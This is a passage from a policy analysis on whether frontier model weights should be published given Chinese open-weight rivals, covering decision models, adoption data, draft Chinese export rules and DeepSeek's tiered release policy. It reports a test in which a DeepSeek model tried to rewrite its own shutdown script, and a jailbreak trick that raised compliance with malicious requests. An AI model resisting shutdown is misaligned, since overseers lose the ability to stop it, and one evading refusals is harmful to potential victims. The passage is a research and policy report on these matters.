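A secret Chinese model would help only the Chinese state and whoever it chose to share it with. This case is plausible, since Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Beijing is moving towards keeping its most sensitive models for domestic use. Withholding American weights would still keep the capability from everyone else, but defenders would be in a bad position. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes a scenario in which a Chinese laboratory built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did. The Chinese government would then have had first use of a system that can autonomously find software flaws and combine them into attacks. American software companies would have had no head start on defence and might not have known about the danger.

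If the rival sold access but kept the weights, the risk of misuse would depend largely on its safeguards, which could be weak. Anthropic cites a test by CAISI in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Even so, the Chinese company would see every request and could ban the user. An ordinary criminal might accept that risk, but a terrorist group planning something Beijing opposes would be showing its plans to a company under Beijing's control. Published American weights would let the group avoid that exposure. But withholding them would leave foreign businesses relying on a service that the Chinese government could order its owner to switch off, much as Washington did with Fable.

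Throughout 2026 the rival trailed the frontier closely and published its weights. In July Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. Moonshot had sold only access to it for eleven days before publishing the weights.

### The two-period example with a rival

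As in the earlier two-period example, b is the benefit and h the possible harm in each period, p is the chance that the model is harmful, and waiting one period reveals whether it is. Now suppose that, with probability r, a rival publishes an equivalent model at the start of the second period, whether or not it is harmful.

Publishing at once is still worth 2b − 2ph, because the rival's model adds nothing to one that people already have. If the developer waits, there is a probability r that the public gets the rival's model in the second period, which is worth b − ph on average. If the rival doesn't publish, the developer publishes only a harmless model, which is worth (1 − p)b on average. The value of waiting is therefore

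r(b − ph) + (1 − r)(1 − p)b

and waiting is better than publishing at once when

h/b > (1 + (1 − r)p) / (p(2 − r))

With a 10 per cent chance of harm, the threshold is 5.5 if no rival will publish, 7 if the rival has an even chance of publishing, and 10 if it is certain to. Setting b at 1 gives these average values:

| Harm per period (h) | Publish now | Wait, r = 0 | Wait, r = 0.5 | Wait, r = 1 |
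|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 12 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.2 |

When h is 7, the rival-state objection works. The developer should wait if it has no rival, but publish at once if a rival is certain to publish. When h is 12, waiting is better even if the rival is certain to publish, because the public then suffers the harm for one period instead of two.

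The threshold of 10 is the same as for a model that the developer could recall, because in both cases the second period turns out the same whether or not the developer waits. Waiting therefore has no option value when the rival's arrival is certain, but it still prevents harm in the meantime.

The thresholds also depend on how long the danger lasts. If the model stays in use for ten periods instead of two, they are 1.9, 2.6 and 10 for r = 0, 0.5 and 1. Even when the rival has a 90 per cent chance of publishing, the threshold is only 5.7. For a lasting danger, such as help with biological weapons, it therefore matters a great deal whether the rival is certain to publish or only likely to. People who make the objection often move from one to the other without noticing.

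The example assumes that the two models are equally capable and that each does the same harm and good no matter who publishes it. If the rival's model is weaker, waiting prevents more harm than the example suggests. The example also assumes a careless rival. If the rival tested its model and published it only if it was harmless, the threshold would stay at 5.5 no matter how likely the rival was to publish.

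Other changes would favour publishing. For example, a developer that waits may permanently lose users to the rival. If that loss equals half of one period's benefit, the threshold rises from 7 to 8.7 if the rival has an even chance of publishing, and from 10 to 15 if it is certain to publish.

### When a hostile state already has a substitute

The example counts only the harm from models the public can download, so a secret Chinese model would leave r at zero and change nothing. Commey approaches the problem from the other side, with a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute, which it may have built, stolen or downloaded. Withholding can't reduce what that state is able to do, so its abilities drop out of the comparison between publishing and controlled access. These quantities remain:

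- B, the extra everyday benefit per year from publishing
- D, the extra harm per year that defenders prevent because they have the weights
- M, the extra harm per year from opportunistic attackers
- I, the one-time loss from being unable to recall the model

With a yearly discount rate of ρ, publishing with safeguards is better than controlled access by

(B + D − M)/ρ − I

so publishing wins when B + D − M is greater than ρI.

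This partly supports the objection. Control denies defenders the gain D without protecting against the hostile state. But opportunistic attackers still matter, to a degree that depends on where the state got its substitute. If it downloaded a public model, a criminal gang could do the same, and M would be small. If it built the substitute in secret, the gang would have nothing comparable, and M could be as large as if the state had no model.

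The result of Commey's main example depends on how much opportunistic misuse the safeguards on published weights deter. The example sets B at 0.26, M at 0.21 and ρI at 0.13 in arbitrary units, so publishing wins if D is more than 0.08. Commey's formula for harm puts D at about 0.38, so publishing wins. However, M is that low only because Commey optimistically assumes that the safeguards deter most of this misuse. If they deterred none of it, M would be 0.60, D would have to exceed 0.47, and control would win. A hostile state having its own model is therefore not a sufficient reason to publish, even in a calculation that assumes withholding is useless against that state.

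D also includes only what defenders gain beyond what controlled access would give them. If a closed service admits most defenders, D is smaller and the case for publishing is weaker. The case is stronger if the service refuses to read attack logs, as Hugging Face's suppliers did.

### Adoption, standards and influence

Supporters of open weights also argue that withholding them harms the country as a whole. The Microsoft letter says that American leadership will be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether open models spread through every part of the economy. It compares AI with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose freely shared code now supports most of the internet and is part of many American military systems. On this view, a country with the best model in the world could still lose its leadership if everyone else built on another country's models.

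The American government accepts part of this argument. As Commey describes, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and the export of complete American AI systems to allies, but also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls. China's plan of the same month promotes cross-border open-source communities and help for poorer countries. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) see open models as an increasingly important source of soft power for both countries. They recommend that the United States support its open developers more strongly and encourage them to use permissive licences.

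*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how developers adopt a cheap open model and improve it, which attracts more developers. It adds that some Chinese design and training methods are now industry standards. Hardware can follow the same pattern, because programmers who build on a model write tools for it and tune them to the chips it runs on. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* suggests that people who use Alibaba's Qwen might give more business to Chinese cloud companies. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute writes that China is trying to build a complete set of tools connecting open models with Huawei's chips.

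Chinese open models have gained users. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers 15.8 per cent. In September 2025, 63 per cent of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. On OpenRouter, Chinese models produced 73 per cent of the tokens in the latest week tracked by 3 December 2026, and American models 19 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

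Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that they offer about 90 per cent of the capability of an American model at a fraction of the cost. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a company that tracks how businesses use AI. The company found that several Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it follows, at around a fifth of what American models cost.

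Other measures favour American models. UA.News also cites the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that American models received more than 90 per cent of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they had 81 per cent of app downloads. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Hugging Face figures also vary, and a Fortune report that Kumari cites gives Chinese models 41 per cent of downloads in 2025. Nobody can count how often people use the copies they have downloaded to their own machines.

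These figures are good evidence that Chinese models lead among developers who choose open or cheap models, but not that China leads in the use of AI generally. Adoption has not made Chinese AI companies rich. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of the six leading Chinese AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

Depending on Chinese open weights is also less of a problem than depending on a closed service. A German manufacturer that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, and needs Alibaba only for the next version. The stronger worry is about habits and standards, which take longer to change. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in this part of the market. Hsu similarly thinks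 that overly broad restrictions push developers towards Chinese models and hardware, but accepts targeted controls on frontier capability.

### What a leader gives away

Chinese companies have done well from publishing their weights, but an American company at the frontier would have more to lose. Kimi K3's release gave American developers some useful design ideas but no general capability they lacked, because they already had better models. Moonshot lost some potential sales, though with so few chips it would have struggled to serve all those customers itself.

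A follower has no lead to give up by releasing its weights, and it can gain a good deal. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, list prestige abroad and damage to American developers' revenue among five reasons for China's strategy. Tech Policy Press adds that a successful release helps a start-up attract investors and staff.

When the leader publishes its weights, its rivals catch up that day. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That ought to give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts it by about six and a half. Publishing the weights of a frontier American model would eliminate the rest.

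The American lead would probably grow again, because publishing a model doesn't give away the chips that trained it. But Chinese developers would start their next model from the best American one.

China's armed forces would have the weights too. According to Anthropic, they already buy AI systems from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the armed forces could presumably get a Chinese model even if its weights were unpublished. But if an American frontier model's weights were unpublished, the armed forces would have to steal the weights or make do with what they could get through a closed service.

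Open weights are useful to any army, as they are to hospitals and banks, because a system built on them can run without an internet connection and no supplier can monitor it or switch it off. Commey notes that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national-security agencies to make sure that vendors can't disable the AI they depend on, and allowed them to adapt open-source models where ordinary commercial access is unsuitable. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose which armies gain this independence.

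The letter's argument about leadership is therefore much stronger for models some way behind the frontier. To win back users of open models, an American company only needs to publish a model better than the best Chinese open one. A model that scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, between the best Chinese model's 47 and the best American one's 65, would compete for those users while giving Chinese developers only a small improvement over what they had.

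Some American companies are moving in this direction. UA.News reports that Amazon has released its first open-weight model and that Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family. They would still need to compare each dangerous skill separately, because an American model only slightly better than K3.1 Pro on average might be far better at writing exploits.

### A secret military model

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He ranks misuse by criminals and terrorists second. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the armed forces and the Ministry of State Security. He thinks the argument about open weights misses the greater danger, which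 does not depend on whether China publishes its models. To prevent this danger, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against large-scale distillation.

He is right about Chinese models, since an army doesn't need its own country's developers to publish their models in order to use them. But by the same reasoning, the openness of American models is very relevant. If the main danger is that the Chinese armed forces obtain the world's most powerful model, an American developer could cause that by publishing such a model.

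A Chinese decision to publish would also affect his two concerns in opposite ways. It would reduce China's military advantage, because other countries could download the model and prepare defences against it, but it would make misuse more likely, because criminals could download it too. Whether someone should hope that a leading Chinese developer publishes therefore depends on whether they worry more about Chinese power or bioterrorism.

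Critics doubt that a lead in AI models would translate directly into military power. Amodei has written that a China that leads in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers, supply chains and trained units. He argues that an advantage matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other can't counter, such as disabling weapons through cyberattacks the victim can't detect. First place on a general leaderboard is little evidence of that kind of advantage.

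Bauschard's criticism of vague talk about "the lead" is fair, but it applies less to hacking than to drones. Anthropic expects that a government could put a new AI capability into use within weeks. That seems plausible for an exploit, which is only software, but doubtful for a fleet of aircraft. The criticism also doesn't necessarily favour the United States, because a country with more factories could get more military value out of a smaller advantage in models.

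### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei later argued that a lead would also let developers slow down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its chip controls while working with China on safety.

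The United States' current lead of six or seven months is too short for the slowdown he describes, which would take a year or two. In May, Anthropic thought that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be about long enough.

Others conclude from the same lead that there is no time to spare. Kumari reports that President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as putting the American lead at six to nine months and concluding that "every month counts". If every month counts in that sense, no lead will ever be large enough to allow time for safety.

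The risk that a rival state reaches the frontier first may be a reason not to slow research, but it is a poor reason to publish frontier weights. Slowing research reduces a country's lead, while withholding the weights helps preserve it. A government worried about losing even one month of its lead over China has a strong reason not to give up six months by letting the weights be published.

In December 2026 Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, described asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need. Several had said that the country should first extend its lead and then feel more comfortable about slowing down. None of them had a clear answer, and Qian concluded from American policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei has also written that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. Anthropic's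 range of 12 to 24 months isn't a clear answer either, because the company presented it as a lead that good policy might achieve and didn't promise to slow down on reaching it.

Qian thinks the difficulty is largely psychological. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people keep finding other reasons to believe that China is winning. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but can't turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks people also treat the popularity of Chinese open weights as evidence about the frontier, when it mostly isn't. The signatories of the Microsoft letter would reply that adoption matters for its own sake. Both could be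 right, in which case a lack of open American models is no reason to hurry at the frontier.

ChinaTalk suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, because Chinese developers depend so much on following American ones. Without distillation and other ways of following, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for another six months to test it, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay about the same. This argument would fail if Chinese developers no longer needed American models to learn from, or if the models leaked or their weights were stolen during the delay.

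The estimate for computing power leads to a similar conclusion. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same, one doubling is worth a little over three months. American developers could give up half their computing power and still expect to be ahead, although a lead of six and a half months would shrink to about three. Qian could not get anyone to say whether that would be acceptable.

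A larger lead may also create dangers. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed that American companies were about to build human-level AI. Anthropic instead expects a large lead to improve the prospects for safety talks with China. There is little evidence for either prediction, because the American lead has so far been a matter of months.

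## Would a rival state publish its strongest models?

The rival-state objection is strongest if China is certain to publish whatever it builds. The many good models Chinese companies have released since January 2025 are some evidence that it would, but those models trailed the best American ones overall, and in late 2026 the Chinese government and several companies began to attach conditions to future releases.

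### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model, even commercially. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek finished a first version only a couple of months after OpenAI released o1, the model it roughly matched.

Moonshot published Kimi K2 that July, and in December DeepSeek published V3.2, which it described as slightly behind the top American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had tested V3.2 for safety first, which was normal among Chinese developers. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which had published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of the models, or about 31.

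By June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were releasing highly capable open-weight models, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. On 13 August DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro and Alibaba published the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model (Lv, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, 2026).

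Chinese companies never published all their models, though. In 2025 Alibaba sold access to its largest model, Qwen3-Max, but did not release the weights, and ByteDance did the same with the main models behind its Doubao chatbot.

The Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Graham Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press, concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in publishing them. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because people in China have to verify their identity to get online and the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

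This record shows what Chinese companies do with models that trail the frontier. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a leading model, because no Chinese developer has yet had one that was clearly the world's best at hacking or biology.

### Why openness suits a company that is behind

Publishing a model's weights lets foreign hosts serve customers that a Chinese company has too few chips to serve. It also makes the model usable by customers who distrust Chinese companies. A European bank that refuses to send its records to Beijing may still run a Chinese model itself. ChinaTalk (2026) credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust and users worldwide, but at the cost of revenue.

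Chinese officials and their advisers have their own reasons to support open source. China Policy's *Institutionalising open source* quotes a May 2026 report in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, that called open source a way to "concentrate collective force" by spreading the cost. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology while the United States offers few cheap open models.

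Some of these reasons would weaken if a Chinese company took the lead. With enough chips, it could serve its own customers and charge them more. Schaefer points out that rising training costs already make closed models more tempting. Meinhardt and colleagues add that government support has played a substantial part in the success of open models and may not continue. But many foreign companies would still distrust a service in Beijing and avoid it even if it had the best model, so a leading Chinese company would have more reason to publish than a leading American one.

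### Openness and control in Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, called the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi first urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Some listeners took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its models.

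Xi's second point was that AI must be secure and controllable. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He ended by asking for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

Webster warns against treating either half as a decision. The phrase about open source goes back to a Chinese AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed, and Chinese leaders have long paired development with security without saying which comes first. The warning about loss of control was newer, and Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that Xi was not known to have mentioned this risk specifically about AI before. Nine days earlier he had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026).

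Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told DigiChina that officials treated the dangers of the models themselves as distant while Chinese models lagged, and became more concerned as the models approached the frontier. This is a plausible explanation for the change, and if it is right, past releases are a poor guide to future ones, because official caution grows with the models' abilities.

The government's technical advice has moved in the same direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a non-binding safety framework from September 2025 that responded to the spread of open-source models and covered biological and chemical weapons. Actualno reports that the next version, from September 2026, included the first warning that the most powerful models might get round their safeguards and resist shutdown.

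### The draft export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that they would need a licence to export (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

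The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model crossed any one of three thresholds. This technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), the source code, the design, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. ChinaTalk checked which Chinese models were over each threshold, using Epoch AI's figures for the first two:

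| Threshold | Chinese models over it on 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training took at least 10²⁶ operations | None released; the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Among the global top ten | Depends on the ranking |

The first threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, matches one in a 2023 American executive order. On its own it would miss most of the best Chinese models, because they use only a small part of the network for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for every weight in use. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold only after about 175 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.4 trillion weights would reach it after about 7 trillion tokens. The second threshold covers these models, but a developer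 can avoid it by building a slightly smaller model.

The third threshold gives officials wide discretion. A model can qualify by overall performance, skill at a specialised task, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or "others", and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. No Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's new index, but several would probably qualify by use, since Chinese models produce most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

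The exceptions matter at least as much as the thresholds. In answers reprinted by IT之家, the Commerce Ministry said the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3's published weights would therefore stay free to use, despite the model's size. A company that wanted to publish a new model above a threshold would get an automatic licence or similar treatment, and could export the model almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. Selling access through an app or programming interface would need no export licence.

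These companies had to start obeying part of the draft when it was not yet law. Since 16 October, they have had to register before transferring a listed technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad or coming under foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say this includes licensing a model's weights, and the duty also covers exports already under way. ChinaTalk reports that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a registration requirement, and suggests that the government wants better information before it decides what to license.

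On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) adds that officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. The broadcaster wanted to reassure people, but its report is at least consistent with the promise of quick approval.

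The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described it as a proposal whose scope was unsettled. The draft does not appear to have become final since, and the promised easy licences will have no legal force until it does. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to release large models quickly before the rules are final, because anything already public will be exempt.

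The draft rule most likely to stop a dangerous release is a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. An automatic licence would not permit the export of a banned technology. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to a general model that is excellent at writing exploits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that it may matter whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for sensitive uses. If so, the ban would not cover most general models.

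### Limits that companies set themselves

In November, Ding and Anderson (2026) reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. They did not name the model or give Alibaba's reason. Alibaba still publishes the weights of smaller models. On 4 December it released those of a 35-billion-parameter model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

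Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material about attacks from the training data was cheap and useful but could not eliminate the risk. Fine-tuning may undo the removal once other people have the weights.

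A safety review doesn't guarantee that a developer will withhold a dangerous model. Z.ai ran security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August, but the published model could still build complete exploits.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. It said it remained committed to open weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), however, a model that DeepSeek approves for its online service will now need separate approval before the company publishes the weights. TechNode and Inc. Russia (2026) describe three levels:

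| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | More analysis and safeguards, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

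DeepSeek will give each model separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model with an ordinary overall score can therefore reach L3 because of one dangerous skill. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it can delay releasing the weights, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities. It may still sell access to the model.

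The company will also test models without its online service's filters. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

This is a considerable change for a company that received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) in July. But DeepSeek will decide for itself whether its margin is sufficient, and its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, as Actualno reports. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not said it will close any particular model.

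A model's level also drops as other models improve. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 100 on a hacking test when the best closed model scores 95 and the best open one scores 80, which puts it at L3. Six months later the best closed model scores 120, and the DeepSeek model drops to L2. When another company publishes a model that scores 105, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. The policy may therefore delay publication by some months instead of preventing it.

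The policy also would not have blocked most of what DeepSeek has published so far. V4 Pro, for instance, was months behind the closed frontier in hacking, so its cyber skills would not have put it at L3. The strictest condition will apply when DeepSeek catches up, which is the case the rival-state objection is about.

Z.ai has not published a comparable commitment, but in November three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI wrote a framework for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter warning thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. DeepSeek did not help write that framework, but its policy refers to red lines from an earlier one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

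### Safety, trade secrets, leverage or money?

How long this restraint lasts depends on the reasons for it. The Commerce Ministry says that criminals or other hostile groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical systems. If safety is the main reason, China should hold back models that are good at hacking or biology, whatever their size, and keep publishing the rest. DeepSeek's levels and the cuts by Tencent and Moonshot fit this well, but the draft's three thresholds fit poorly because a model's size and popularity are weak indicators of how dangerous it is.

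Another reason could be to protect intellectual property. In that case China would probably restrict the methods and designs that foreign companies lack, and lift the restrictions as the technology becomes outdated. The draft also restricts chip designs, and the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, an AI agent company that had moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing had the deal reversed. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so officials may not separate this motive from security.

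The draft's easy licensing for open releases is hard to explain as a way to protect either the public or trade secrets. A Chinese company might face a full review before installing a powerful model on one foreign customer's machines, but get quick approval to publish the same model to everyone.

The draft makes more sense if Beijing wants foreigners to keep using Chinese models while it gains the power to stop new releases, which is how Thorbecke reads it in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*. There is a precedent from 2020, when China added algorithms to the same catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If Beijing wants leverage, restrictions should follow diplomatic disputes and friendly countries should get better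 terms. The commerce ministry has already promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai. In September the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese AI companies, but it did not mention withholding models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化*.

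This leverage is limited because Beijing could threaten only to withhold the next version. That threat would be more serious if Chinese models led the world, but empty if a good American open model were available.

Companies may also withhold their strongest models to make money. Alibaba kept its flagship and published small models, as one would expect from a business that sells access to its best product. It did so a few weeks after the draft rules, so official pressure could also explain the choice, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether money or pressure mattered more.

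The evidence that safety is a motive is strongest for hacking, where the government and several companies have acted at about the same time. Leverage explains the licensing exceptions better than safety does. China could have several motives at once, but each would lead to different exceptions. If China were concerned about safety, it would publish a leading model that was harmless, whereas if it wanted leverage, it might withhold that model. If the concern were trade secrets, officials might let a company publish a dangerous model built by familiar methods.

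### When the rival sometimes holds back

The two-period example from earlier sections can show how much such restraint matters. In that example, a rival publishes an equivalent model with probability r, whether or not the model is harmful. Suppose instead that the rival tests its models and holds back a share c of the harmful ones that it would otherwise publish. The probability that it publishes the model if the model is harmful is then

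R = r(1 − c)

If the model is harmless, the developer that waited will publish it in the second period, so the public gets a harmless model then whatever the rival does. Only R therefore affects the value of waiting, and the earlier formula for the threshold (the ratio of harm to benefit above which waiting is better) still holds with R in place of r. With a 10 per cent chance of harm and a rival that is 90 per cent likely to publish, the threshold is 9.2 if the rival is careless. If the rival holds back two-thirds of the harmful models it would otherwise publish, R falls to 0.3 and the threshold to 6.3. A developer facing a possible harm of seven times the benefit should publish at once in the first case and wait in the second, even though the rival still publishes nearly all its harmless models.

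A long list of Chinese open releases therefore doesn't establish that withholding is pointless. The objection depends on how often China would publish a model that is dangerous in the relevant way, and few Chinese models provide evidence about that. GLM-5.3 is the most worrying case so far, because Z.ai reviewed its security and published it anyway.

Restraint by one company isn't enough, because the public needs only one substitute. Suppose seven Chinese developers each have an equivalent harmful model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

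1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

If each company has a 30 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. In practice their decisions are not independent, because the companies watch each other and answer to the same government. But the calculation shows why a rule that binds all of them would change the argument much more than DeepSeek's policy does. The October draft could become such a rule for hacking if officials applied its ban on malicious code to general models. If they instead grant automatic licences to everyone who wants to publish, the draft will hardly reduce the chance that at least one company does.

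China's restraint may also depend on what American developers do. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available. If an American company published a frontier model, a DeepSeek model with slightly weaker hacking skills would fall to L1 for that risk, and DeepSeek could publish it after ordinary checks. DeepSeek can change its policy at any time, but while the policy stands, American companies that withhold their weights help keep the policy's stricter conditions in force.

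## What can a government do about weights published abroad?

The American government cannot directly control whether DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model, but it can restrict who uses the weights in the United States. Officials considered doing so in July 2026.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

In 2025 a committee of several departments had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to listed companies. The administration held back because it feared raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that officials had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security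 and accepted liability for any breach.

The launch of Kimi K3 revived these plans. Four days later, on 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban leading Chinese models. On 22 July Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and that blacklisting was an option. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Bessent and Kratsios were said to want a harsher approach, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was more sympathetic to keeping Chinese models available. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

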